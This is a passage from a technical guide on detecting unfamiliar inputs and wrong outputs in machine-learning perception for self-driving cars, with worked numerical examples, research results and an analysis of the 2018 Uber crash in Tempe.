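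A monitor may test a single image, checking within a fraction of a second whether it is out-of-distribution, or it may test a stream, collecting many images to see whether the group differs from the development data. A single-image test might catch a stop sign wrapped in plastic. Detecting a lens that slowly turns yellow takes a stream test, because no single image looks wrong.

### Three ways to score one image

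Most methods for single images calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. The simplest uses the model's confidence. A classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The monitor takes the largest probability and rejects the image if it is too low. Suppose a sign classifier produces 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "give way". The largest probability is

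e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

If an unfamiliar object produces scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the largest probability is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor accepts the first image and rejects the second.

This method can fail because a model can be confident about inputs unlike its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. The method also rejects images that resemble the training data but are ambiguous.

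A second method measures distance. Just before its last layer, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features. Engineers run the training images through the network, calculate the average features of each class and measure how much the features vary around those averages. For a new image, the monitor finds the distance to the nearest class average, counted in units of that variation. This is the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a class has two unrelated features with averages of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. For an image with features of 12 and 7, the squared distance is

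((12 − 10) / 2)² + ((7 − 5) / 0.5)² = 1 + 16 = 17

An image with features of 14 and 5 is further from the average in ordinary distance, but it scores only 4 because the first feature normally varies that much.

A distance-based monitor fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis method scored an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a random novel image as stranger than a random familiar one, so a perfect monitor scores 1.

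Li and colleagues improved the distance method by using only the most revealing combinations of features, which they chose by looking at the novel images. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average with large image classifiers, but the combinations that worked best for one kind of novelty made detection worse for others.

The third method uses an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose second half tries to reconstruct the image from them. Developers train it on familiar images, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor rejects an image if the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels is too large.

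### What SMIRK's monitor rejected

SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, uses an autoencoder to check each pedestrian that its detector reports. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting big changes, such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the road barely affected the autoencoder's error because the background made up most of the picture. They then cropped the image to the detector's box and stretched the contents to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

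The autoencoder compresses this crop by about 97%, and the monitor rejects the crop if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.004 means a typical pixel is off by about 0.06. The developers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. They attributed this to the small number of close-up training images.

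On the verification images, the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid. But it also caused more pedestrians to be missed, and the trade-off looks poor. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections, or about nine correct detections for every false positive. The ratio would be lower in a test with more non-pedestrian objects, since 97% of these images showed a pedestrian.

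Of the discarded detections, 2,546 were of the same figure, a male construction worker. The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes, so the monitor was arguably correct to treat the worker as unusual. But without the monitor, the detector missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 images.

All the discarded detections were within 50 metres of the car, where a missed pedestrian matters most. The developers' internal tests barely revealed this problem, because the monitor discarded only 20 detections in them. Those tests used two other figures in casual and business-casual clothes, which were presumably closer to the training images. Engineers should therefore test a monitor on people who look unusual but are legitimately on the road, such as road workers and wheelchair users, and count how many it rejects.

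### Near and far novelty

Researchers compare detection methods on benchmarks that mix familiar images with novel ones. The widely used OpenOOD benchmark divides the novel images into near and far by how much their meaning differs from the familiar images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the image sets. For a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the far images include handwritten digits and house numbers, and the near images include photographs of 100 other kinds of animals and objects. The near results are more relevant to a car, because its vision system is unlikely to mistake a handwritten digit for a pedestrian.

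The latest results on near novelty are poor. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tested the confidence method on classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, first alone and then combined with a second signal designed to complement existing scores. The table gives the ranges for three networks. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar images that a monitor rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel images.

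| Method | Near: AUROC | Near: false alarms | Far: AUROC | Far: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 74–77% | 66–82% | 85–86% | 49–52% |
| Confidence with the added signal | 78–80% | 63–69% | 88–90% | 41–44% |

Confidence is an old method, but Li and colleagues describe it as still highly competitive. The figures may not carry over to a car's detector, which has far fewer classes than ImageNet, but they are no reason to assume that a monitor will notice when an object is subtly unfamiliar.

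Engineers also cannot rely on a ranking to choose a method. *TASTE* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that no method wins on every benchmark and that the order depends strongly on the data. Researchers may also tune their methods on examples of novel inputs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) searched for new settings on each of its three benchmarks, following official procedures that can include novel validation images. A car manufacturer can tune its monitor only on the novel inputs it has already collected.

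A badly built test can also make a monitor look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a monitor for document images scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly novel class was among the training classes. When the researchers left that class out of training, the score rose to 0.911. They found no sign of the same mistake in 24 standard pairs of data sets, so it is mainly a risk for engineers who build their own tests by relabelling a familiar class as novel.

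### Eighteen hundred false alarms an hour

Even a monitor much better than those in the table would be hard to use on every frame, because novel frames are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of novel frames, wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones, and meets one novel frame in 1,000. In a million frames, it would produce

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct alarms

0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 false alarms

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%. At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, and the monitor raises about 1,800 false alarms in that time. If the monitor performed as the confidence method did on near novelty, it would raise 24,000 to 29,000 false alarms an hour.

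For half its alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to catch 95% of novel frames while rejecting no more than about one familiar frame in 1,050. At that rate, it would still raise 34 false alarms an hour.

Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by checking fewer frames. SMIRK uses its monitor only when the radar predicts a collision and the detector reports a pedestrian, so most frames never reach it. But each remaining false alarm matters more, because it stops the car from braking for a real person.

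Another option is to filter over time, for example by raising an alarm only after five rejected frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, a false alarm would need five errors together:

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

At 36,000 frames an hour, this would happen about once in 90 hours. But the monitor would catch only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of novel objects visible for exactly five frames, and none visible for fewer. It would also react 0.4 seconds later, during which a car at 60 mph travels 11 metres.

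The benefit is much smaller in practice, because false alarms, like missed pedestrians, tend to persist from one frame to the next. If they come in runs of ten frames, the 1,800 rejected frames form 180 runs, each long enough to pass the filter. The driver would still get a false alarm every 20 seconds. Engineers have to measure the filter's benefit on recorded drives, because multiplying the error rates for single frames greatly overstates it.

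SMIRK filters in the opposite direction, under the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". Once the monitor rejects an object, the system ignores it for good. This strongly protects against braking for a cone that looks like a person in one frame out of ten. It also means that a wrong rejection in one frame can stop the car from braking for a pedestrian, even if the detector and the monitor both get the next frame right. The rule works only because SMIRK's operating domain never contains more than one object. On a busy street, the system would need a reliable way to tell which object it had rejected.

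### Noticing that a stream has changed

A two-sample test compares two groups of measurements and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose engineers record the confidence of a sign classifier on ten images from development and ten from last week:

- Development: 0.72, 0.86, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99
- Last week: 0.61, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.87, 0.89, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98

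The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the share of images below it differs most between the two groups. Two of the ten development images have a confidence below 0.90, compared with seven of last week's ten, so the largest gap is 0.5. With only ten images in each group, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time, so the engineers cannot conclude much. If they found the same gap with 100 images in each group, that probability would be less than one in a billion.

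Eight of last week's ten values are at or above the lowest value from development, so if a monitor checked one image at a time, there would be little basis for rejecting those eight images.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the classic study of such tests on images. It compared methods for detecting changes to two collections of small images, ranging from slight noise to missing classes. Images contain too many pixels to test directly, so each method first reduced an image to a few numbers. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probabilities an ordinary classifier gave for each class. With ten classes, the significance threshold for each test has to be ten times stricter, because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm.

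This method detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected just over half of the small shifts, and it detected slight random noise only 10% of the time. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checking images individually may work better for these.

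With enough data, a test can also detect differences that do not matter. The official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, differed significantly, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this did not harm the classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell old images from new, picked the images it most confidently classified as new, and compared the original model's predictions for them with the correct labels. People need to label only these images, which are a small fraction of the total.

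*TASTE* tries to draw the same distinction with a score meant to respond to changes that affect the model's task. It covers harmless, harmful and deliberately deceptive changes, and its results vary substantially between data sets and types of corruption. Validating a method on noise may therefore give little evidence of how well it works on blur.

The greatest difficulty in using these tests on a car is that they assume independent images. An hour on a motorway gives 36,000 frames, but nearly all of them show the same road in the same weather, so they would look like a huge shift every time they were compared with development data from hundreds of roads. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data as an open problem. A manufacturer can partly avoid it by taking one random frame from each of several thousand journeys by different cars. This suits a slow change, such as a new design of sign,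 but takes too long to help a driver who has just entered a snowstorm.

### What no monitor can learn

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can handle every kind of novelty, so better networks and more data will not solve the whole problem. The paper counts detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar inputs, has an expected error that approaches the best achievable as the number of training examples grows. The algorithm must achieve this for every combination of familiar and novel inputs in a given set.

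The first obstacle is that novel and familiar inputs can look alike. Suppose that 1% of familiar images and 50% of novel ones show a sign half hidden by snow, and that nothing else in these images distinguishes the two kinds. If one input in 1,000 is novel, about 95% of the snowy images are familiar, so the monitor should accept them. But if one input in ten is novel, about 85% of the snowy images are novel, so it should reject them. The training data contain no novel images, so they cannot show whether the monitor should accept or reject the snowy ones.

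The second result is that detection can be unlearnable even when novel inputs never overlap with familiar ones. This can happen when the inputs have infinitely many possible values and the model has limited capacity, as ordinary neural networks do. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and however the model classifies the inputs in a gap, it will be wrong in some possible case.

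These theorems concern the worst case, and different assumptions can give different results. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are so many possible images that this result has little practical use. More usefully, they prove that detection is learnable, with a suitable model, if some minimum distance separates novel inputs from familiar ones. This fits the better benchmark scores for far novelty. Near novelty may overlap with familiar inputs, so detecting it may not be learnable, and Fang and colleagues don't establish when it is.

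In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so the problem is not just one of choosing the threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of training examples depend on the case. This makes detection learnable in several more situations, such as when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap and their probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri think that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

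A safety case can therefore claim that the monitor caught a measured share of particular kinds of out-of-distribution input, such as snow-covered signs or signs from countries missing from the training data, but it should not claim that the monitor detects such inputs in general.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A more basic objection would apply even to a monitor that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should prevent errors, and that novelty is a poor proxy for them. A model can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one, as SMIRK's detector was about the construction worker.

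In one of their examples, the accuracy of a small-image classifier fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when they raised the brightness. Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 bright ones, and a perfect novelty monitor rejects all the bright ones. The monitor stops 196 errors but also discards 804 correct answers. It misses the 63 errors on ordinary images, which are about a quarter of all the errors.

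Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect monitor in 54 experiments, which covered new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. They knew which images were novel, so they rejected all of those and counted the remaining errors. When the novel images came from new classes, the monitor still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most experiments. It missed more with altered images and attacks. They also compared six real monitors and found that the monitors' ranking for detecting novelty differed from their ranking for detecting errors. A manufacturer that chose its monitor by a novelty benchmark might therefore not get the one that detects errors best.

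Their remedy is to test monitors on labelled data and count how many wrong answers the monitors stop and how many correct ones they discard. They also recommend fitting the monitor without the training images that the model gets wrong, so that the monitor doesn't learn to treat those images as safe. With one monitor, this raised the share of errors detected from 75% to 77% with almost no increase in false alarms.

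The argument is weakest for new classes. Guérin and colleagues accept that if a classifier has no category for an object, its answer must be wrong, so novelty and error coincide. This would happen if a car that recognises stop signs met an entirely new type of sign, and detecting novelty would then be the right aim for a monitor.

Another argument for novelty detection comes from the safety case. Verification shows that the object detector works on inputs like those in the test set. If the car meets something very different, nobody has evidence beforehand that it will be safe, even if the detector turns out to be right. On this view, a novelty alarm warns that the evidence no longer applies, which is useful even when the detector's answer is correct. This is a good reason to record the image and investigate it later, but a weaker reason to stop the car from braking for a person it has correctly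 recognised.

Li and colleagues criticise the same methods for almost the opposite reason. They object that a confidence score measures the model's uncertainty between labels, when it is supposed to measure whether the input is novel. For Guérin and colleagues, that would be less of a fault, because a model is more likely to be wrong when that uncertainty is high.

Guérin and colleagues' case is persuasive for any monitor that can override the detector while the car is moving. However, their test depends on labelled examples, so it can only measure how well a monitor handles unexpected inputs that engineers have already collected. They suggest including novel images in the test data, which would at least show whether the monitor handles both kinds of error. For SMIRK, counting both would have let the developers compare 2,762 discarded pedestrians with 307 prevented false positives and decide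 whether the trade-off was acceptable.

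## How are wrong outputs detected and kept from causing harm?

Engineers look for wrong outputs by comparing them with, for example, the model's own confidence, a second sensor or the laws of physics. They need these checks even if a monitor flags every unfamiliar input, because a model can also be wrong about familiar ones. In recent tests, though, monitors missed many errors or raised many false alarms, so the rest of the system has to limit the harm from undetected errors.

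### What a confidence score can show

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, each with a confidence of 0.9. If about 900 of them are real, the score is well calibrated. If only 800 are real, the detector is overconfident, and engineers can adjust its scores so that 0.9 becomes 0.8.

Calibrating a detector's scores does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A detector that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can pick out its errors. Calibration also depends on the labelled images engineers used, so scores calibrated on daylight images may be misleading at night. And if the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no score to check.

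Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, describe two other ways to get a score. In the first, the network learns to report a confidence, c, alongside its answer. During training, the program moves each answer towards the correct one when c is low. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and reports c = 0.5, the program grades it as if it had given

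0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

A penalty for low confidence stops the network from using this help every time. The resulting c is not a probability, so engineers must find a safe threshold by testing, and do so again whenever the model changes.

The second method makes many slightly altered copies of an input, mostly by changing the features that matter most to the answer. Its score is the share of copies that get the same answer as the original. A low score means the answer is fragile, but a high score is less informative because a model can give the same wrong answer to every copy of an unfamiliar input.

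*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns against treating any such score as a probability or using it to calculate reliability. This is sound advice for a safety case, because even a calibrated score is only a frequency measured on one set of data. Engineers can still use a low score as a reason to slow down or look again.

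### Comparing sensors and checking against the world

If several sensors observe the same object, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. They also explain why engineers cannot assume independence. Rain may make all five sensors worse, but their errors will probably differ, so a comparison can reveal them. If an object was missing from the training data of all five, they may all miss it in the same way. If this happens with one object in 50, the majority cannot be right more than 98% of the time, however many sensors are used.

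The pattern of disagreement can also suggest a cause. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a system that predicts what each sensor should report next and compares the predictions with the actual readings. If only one sensor differs from its prediction, it may be faulty. If all the front cameras differ, the sun may be dazzling them. If most of the sensors differ, something has probably changed on the road, such as a new object coming into view.

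Engineers can also check outputs against what is physically possible. Picardi and colleagues note that a pedestrian cannot disappear or jump to another part of the scene, so a bounding box that does either indicates a fault. AMLAS uses the same idea to correct errors: if a pedestrian vanishes for a few frames, the car can assume that the person is still there. But this check works only after the detector has found the pedestrian at least once.

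Context can also help identify false detections. A 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway, so Picardi and colleagues would count the detection as false if satellite positioning places the car on a motorway. This rule could be wrong during roadworks, or where an ordinary road runs beside the motorway and satellite positioning places the car on the wrong road. It would be safer to treat the sign as doubtful and check it against the map and the speed of other traffic.

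Both kinds of check catch only errors that produce implausible outputs. If a detector reads a 40 mph sign as 50 mph on a road where either limit is possible, neither check will catch the error.

### What recent monitors catch

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, partly because the test required accurate boxes (an IoU of at least 0.7). One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach. Another measured four properties of the image, including brightness and colour saturation. The third compared the network's internal features with those recorded when its detections were correct.

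The final column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct images rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

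The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and the outputs for about three quarters of those were correct. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The monitor of internal features alone achieved nearly the same error rate while rejecting only 11% of the images.

The comparison slightly understates the position monitor's performance, because engineers have a reason to reject an image from outside the permitted approach even if the network's output is correct. The image-property monitor also did better when the researchers altered the images, though under strong blur it caught every error only by rejecting every image. The monitor of internal features did much worse on altered images. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and this monitor caught only about 6% of the failures. Dario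 and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

*TRIM* (2026), which monitors a network that locates objects in three dimensions, shows the same trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. Its best version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when set to catch half of the failures, 64% when set to catch 90%, and 76% when set to catch 95%. In one comparison at the 95% setting, using eight frames instead of one lowered the rate from 83% to 77%.

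*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors for driving models that plan a path and explain their reasoning in words. The monitors check whether the path matches the explanation. In a test with nine unsafe plans and 91 safe ones, the weaker monitors flagged five or six of the unsafe plans and 28 to 44 of the safe ones. Monitors that took account of the lanes did better but still flagged 18 to 38 safe plans. Nine unsafe plans are too few to rank the monitors precisely. Some of the unsafe plans matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them.

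Requiring repeated warnings can cause a monitor to miss many unsafe situations. The monitor proposed in *EvoEye* (2026) detected only 34.7% of unsafe driving scenarios when it had to give ten warnings in a row.

Most alarms from monitors like these may be false, so the first response to an alarm should be mild, such as releasing the accelerator. The system also has to stay acceptably safe when a wrong output triggers no alarm.

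### Voting over frames

A system can tolerate errors without detecting them by combining its outputs from several frames, as in AMLAS's example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames. If errors are independent between frames, a majority vote over five frames is wrong 5.8% of the time.

Now suppose that half of the errors have a cause that affects all five frames together, such as a parked van in front of the pedestrian. This happens in 10% of the series. In the other 90%, each frame has an 11.1% chance of an independent error, which keeps the detector's overall error rate at 20%. The majority is wrong in only 1.15% of these series, so the total is

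0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.11

The error rate is about 11%, nearly twice the first estimate. Adding more frames cannot reduce it below 10%, because voting cannot correct an error that every frame shares. As with filtered alarms, engineers have to measure the benefit on recorded drives.

Voting also takes time. At ten frames a second, five frames take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 7 metres. Braking as soon as three frames agree can cut this to 0.3 seconds, or about 4 metres. Voting also needs a reliable way to match an object in one frame with the same object in the next, because otherwise the votes may be about different objects.

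### Redundant channels

A redundant channel is a second means of doing the same job, such as a radar that detects obstacles alongside a camera. Engineers have to decide what the car does when the two disagree. Suppose each channel misses 5% of obstacles and reports a nonexistent one in 1% of clear scenes, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses 0.25% of obstacles but brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of clear scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, it brakes unnecessarily in just 0.01% of clear scenes but misses 9.75% of obstacles.

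SMIRK brakes only when both its radar and its camera detect something. This suits a car with a driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but a miss is much more serious in a car without one.

A second copy of the same model adds little protection because it will make the same errors. Developers can train the copies on different data or in a different order, but Adelard warns that the effect is unpredictable and that each version needs its own tests. Varying the training also doesn't fix an incomplete requirement or a wrong label shared by every version. Channels that use different sensors and different methods are more likely to fail at different times. The same applies to monitors, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for an analysis of anything that could disable both a sensor and its monitor, such as a shared input.

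### Slower driving and simpler controllers

In degraded operation, the system continues with more limited goals. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, so a detector whose range has fallen from 80 metres to 40 may still be good enough at the lower speed. Engineers need evidence that the remaining sensors are adequate for this mode. They also need a plan in case every sensor fails, which Bloomfield and colleagues call an "eyes closed" strategy. The simplest is to slow down and stop, using the information the car had before its sensors failed.

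The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, lets a simple controller take over from a complex one. In a car, the complex controller, which may use machine learning, normally drives. The simple controller can do less, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A third program monitors the car's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the car safe.

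The timing of the switch is critical. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller takes 0.3 seconds to act and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs

20 × 0.3 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 39 metres

If the switching program checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel another 2 metres before the next check. The program therefore has to switch at about 41 metres. If it switches at 30 metres, the car will hit the obstacle even though the simple controller works as designed.

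With the right threshold, engineers can show that the car will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, whatever the neural network does. This requires a distance measurement that does not depend on the network, a verified controller, working brakes and a road with enough grip. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using machine learning in the monitors in this kind of design, because the monitors need more assurance than the sensor they protect.

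Simplex is much better at stopping bad steering or braking commands than at finding errors in perception. A radar can measure the distance to a wall, but no simple program can tell whether a camera image contains a stop sign. If one could, engineers would probably use it instead of the network, a point Adelard makes about AI systems generally. The approach works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a simulator can test a robot's planned movements before the robot makes them. The planner can then be wrong often, as long as the simulator reliably rejects its unsafe plans.

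### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
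|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
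| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Without those positions it could not calculate her speed, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she walked across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted the path of a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

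In Tempe, the software needed to keep the object's track separate from its label, because a new label doesn't change where an object is or has been. A vote on the labels would not have helped, since none of them was right. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping both possibilities open when a system cannot tell a bicycle from a pedestrian, and choosing an action that is safe for either. In Tempe, that would have meant braking for something steadily approaching the car's lane.

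The car had time to stop. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly it could build up braking. When the software detected the danger, 1.4 seconds after first labelling her a bicycle, only about 22 metres remained.

The car then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and it applied whenever preventing a collision seemed to require more braking than the software was permitted to use. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. Afterwards, the software still did not use its full permitted braking, because it did so only if that would prevent the collision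 completely, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Braking at the permitted limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the danger was recognised would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. IIHS estimates that a pedestrian hit at 20 mph has about a 1% risk of death. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. That limit would have removed much of this benefit, so it was also unsuitable for an emergency.

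Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a test-track reconstruction, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

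Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification, allow for jaywalking, and brake to reduce the severity of a crash. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. Uber said the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The claim is plausible, but Uber already knew the scenario, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

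### Can a person take over in time?

Uber's final protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even an attentive driver much.

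Working conditions and poor supervision contributed to this, as well as any carelessness by the operator. Uber's test fleet as a whole had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and watching a system that seldom needs help is dull. Fortune reported that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB found that the company had tools for supervising its operators but did not use them adequately. A single case cannot show how common over-reliance is, but a milder example occurred in the Articulate Pro hospital trial, in which a pathologist noticed a suspicious spot and expected the AI to flag it.

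Even an attentive driver needs time to regain full control from an automated car. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. At 60 mph, a car travels nearly a kilometre in that time. Drivers can press the brake much sooner than they can regain full control, but a test that measures only how soon they touch the wheel will make the handover look safer than it is.

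People also lose skills they rarely practise, and they usually have to help the system when conditions are hardest. Because the system's actions can be hard to understand, a person may override it when it is behaving safely. If it is unclear who is in control, the person and the system may both act, or neither may.

These are good reasons not to rely on a driver for emergencies, but they do not justify removing people from every decision. AI often performs tasks that no conventional program can do, so a person may be the only backup. People can also notice that something is wrong before anyone knows the cause. The pathologists in the hospital trial had time to examine the tissue and the skill to diagnose it. In one phase, they had also locked their own report before seeing the AI's answer. A driver with one second to react may have the skill, but does not have the time or an earlier judgment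 of their own.

A handover plan needs an automatic response that keeps the system safe until the person has taken control, and continues to do so if nobody takes over. Engineers should test the plan with people who have been supervising for hours, rather than with volunteers who know that an alarm is coming.

### Leaving the operating domain

SACE, York's companion method to AMLAS, has a separate stage for when a system operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Engineers have to show that the system detects when it is leaving its operating domain, stays safe while crossing the boundary, and has a strategy for minimising risk once outside. This stage has changed little since 2022, as most of the changes in version 1.1, released in July 2026, concern verification.

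A system often needs a proxy to detect the boundary of its permitted operating conditions. For example, a car that cannot measure rainfall directly can use the point at which its automatic wipers switch to their fastest setting. The wipers do this at a rainfall below the permitted limit, which leaves a margin. Engineers must also consider what happens if the system detects the boundary too early, too late or by mistake.

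A system operating near the boundary of its operating domain may cross that boundary repeatedly. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can steer itself only in wide channels. If the channel keeps narrowing and widening, the ship may repeatedly hand control to its crew, perhaps when they are not ready. One remedy is to treat the ship as outside its operating domain for a minimum time after each crossing.

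The safest response depends on the system. An underwater vehicle that has gone too deep can rise again, but a car cannot leave a storm as easily. A drone blown out to sea should not simply land. A system can hand over to a person, but SACE recognises that continuing autonomously may be safest if nobody can take over. Engineers have to justify and test the strategy.

This stage would not have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's car was on a mapped road in dry weather and below its maximum speed, so it was inside the domain that Uber had set. Even a team that monitors the domain's boundary perfectly therefore has to plan for wrong outputs inside it. SACE covers such failures in a separate stage on hazardous failures.

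### Advice to the UK nuclear regulator

Adelard's report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is consultancy advice rather than official policy, describes three ways to justify using an AI component that may fail. Engineers can show that no possible output would cause a hazard, that other parts of the system would prevent the hazard, or that the AI removes greater risks than it introduces. The first is easiest when the output is narrow, for example when physical stops keep a valve within a safe range. Engineers must still show that the AI is worth having, because a random number generator controlling the same valve would also be safe.

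For automated supervision, Adelard recommends checking the operating conditions, the AI's internal state and its outputs, but expects little from the first two. It advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and notes that a monitor of internal state often depends on the component it is supposed to check. Limits on outputs are easier to verify but hard to set, because limits tight enough to guarantee safety may also prevent the AI from doing anything useful.

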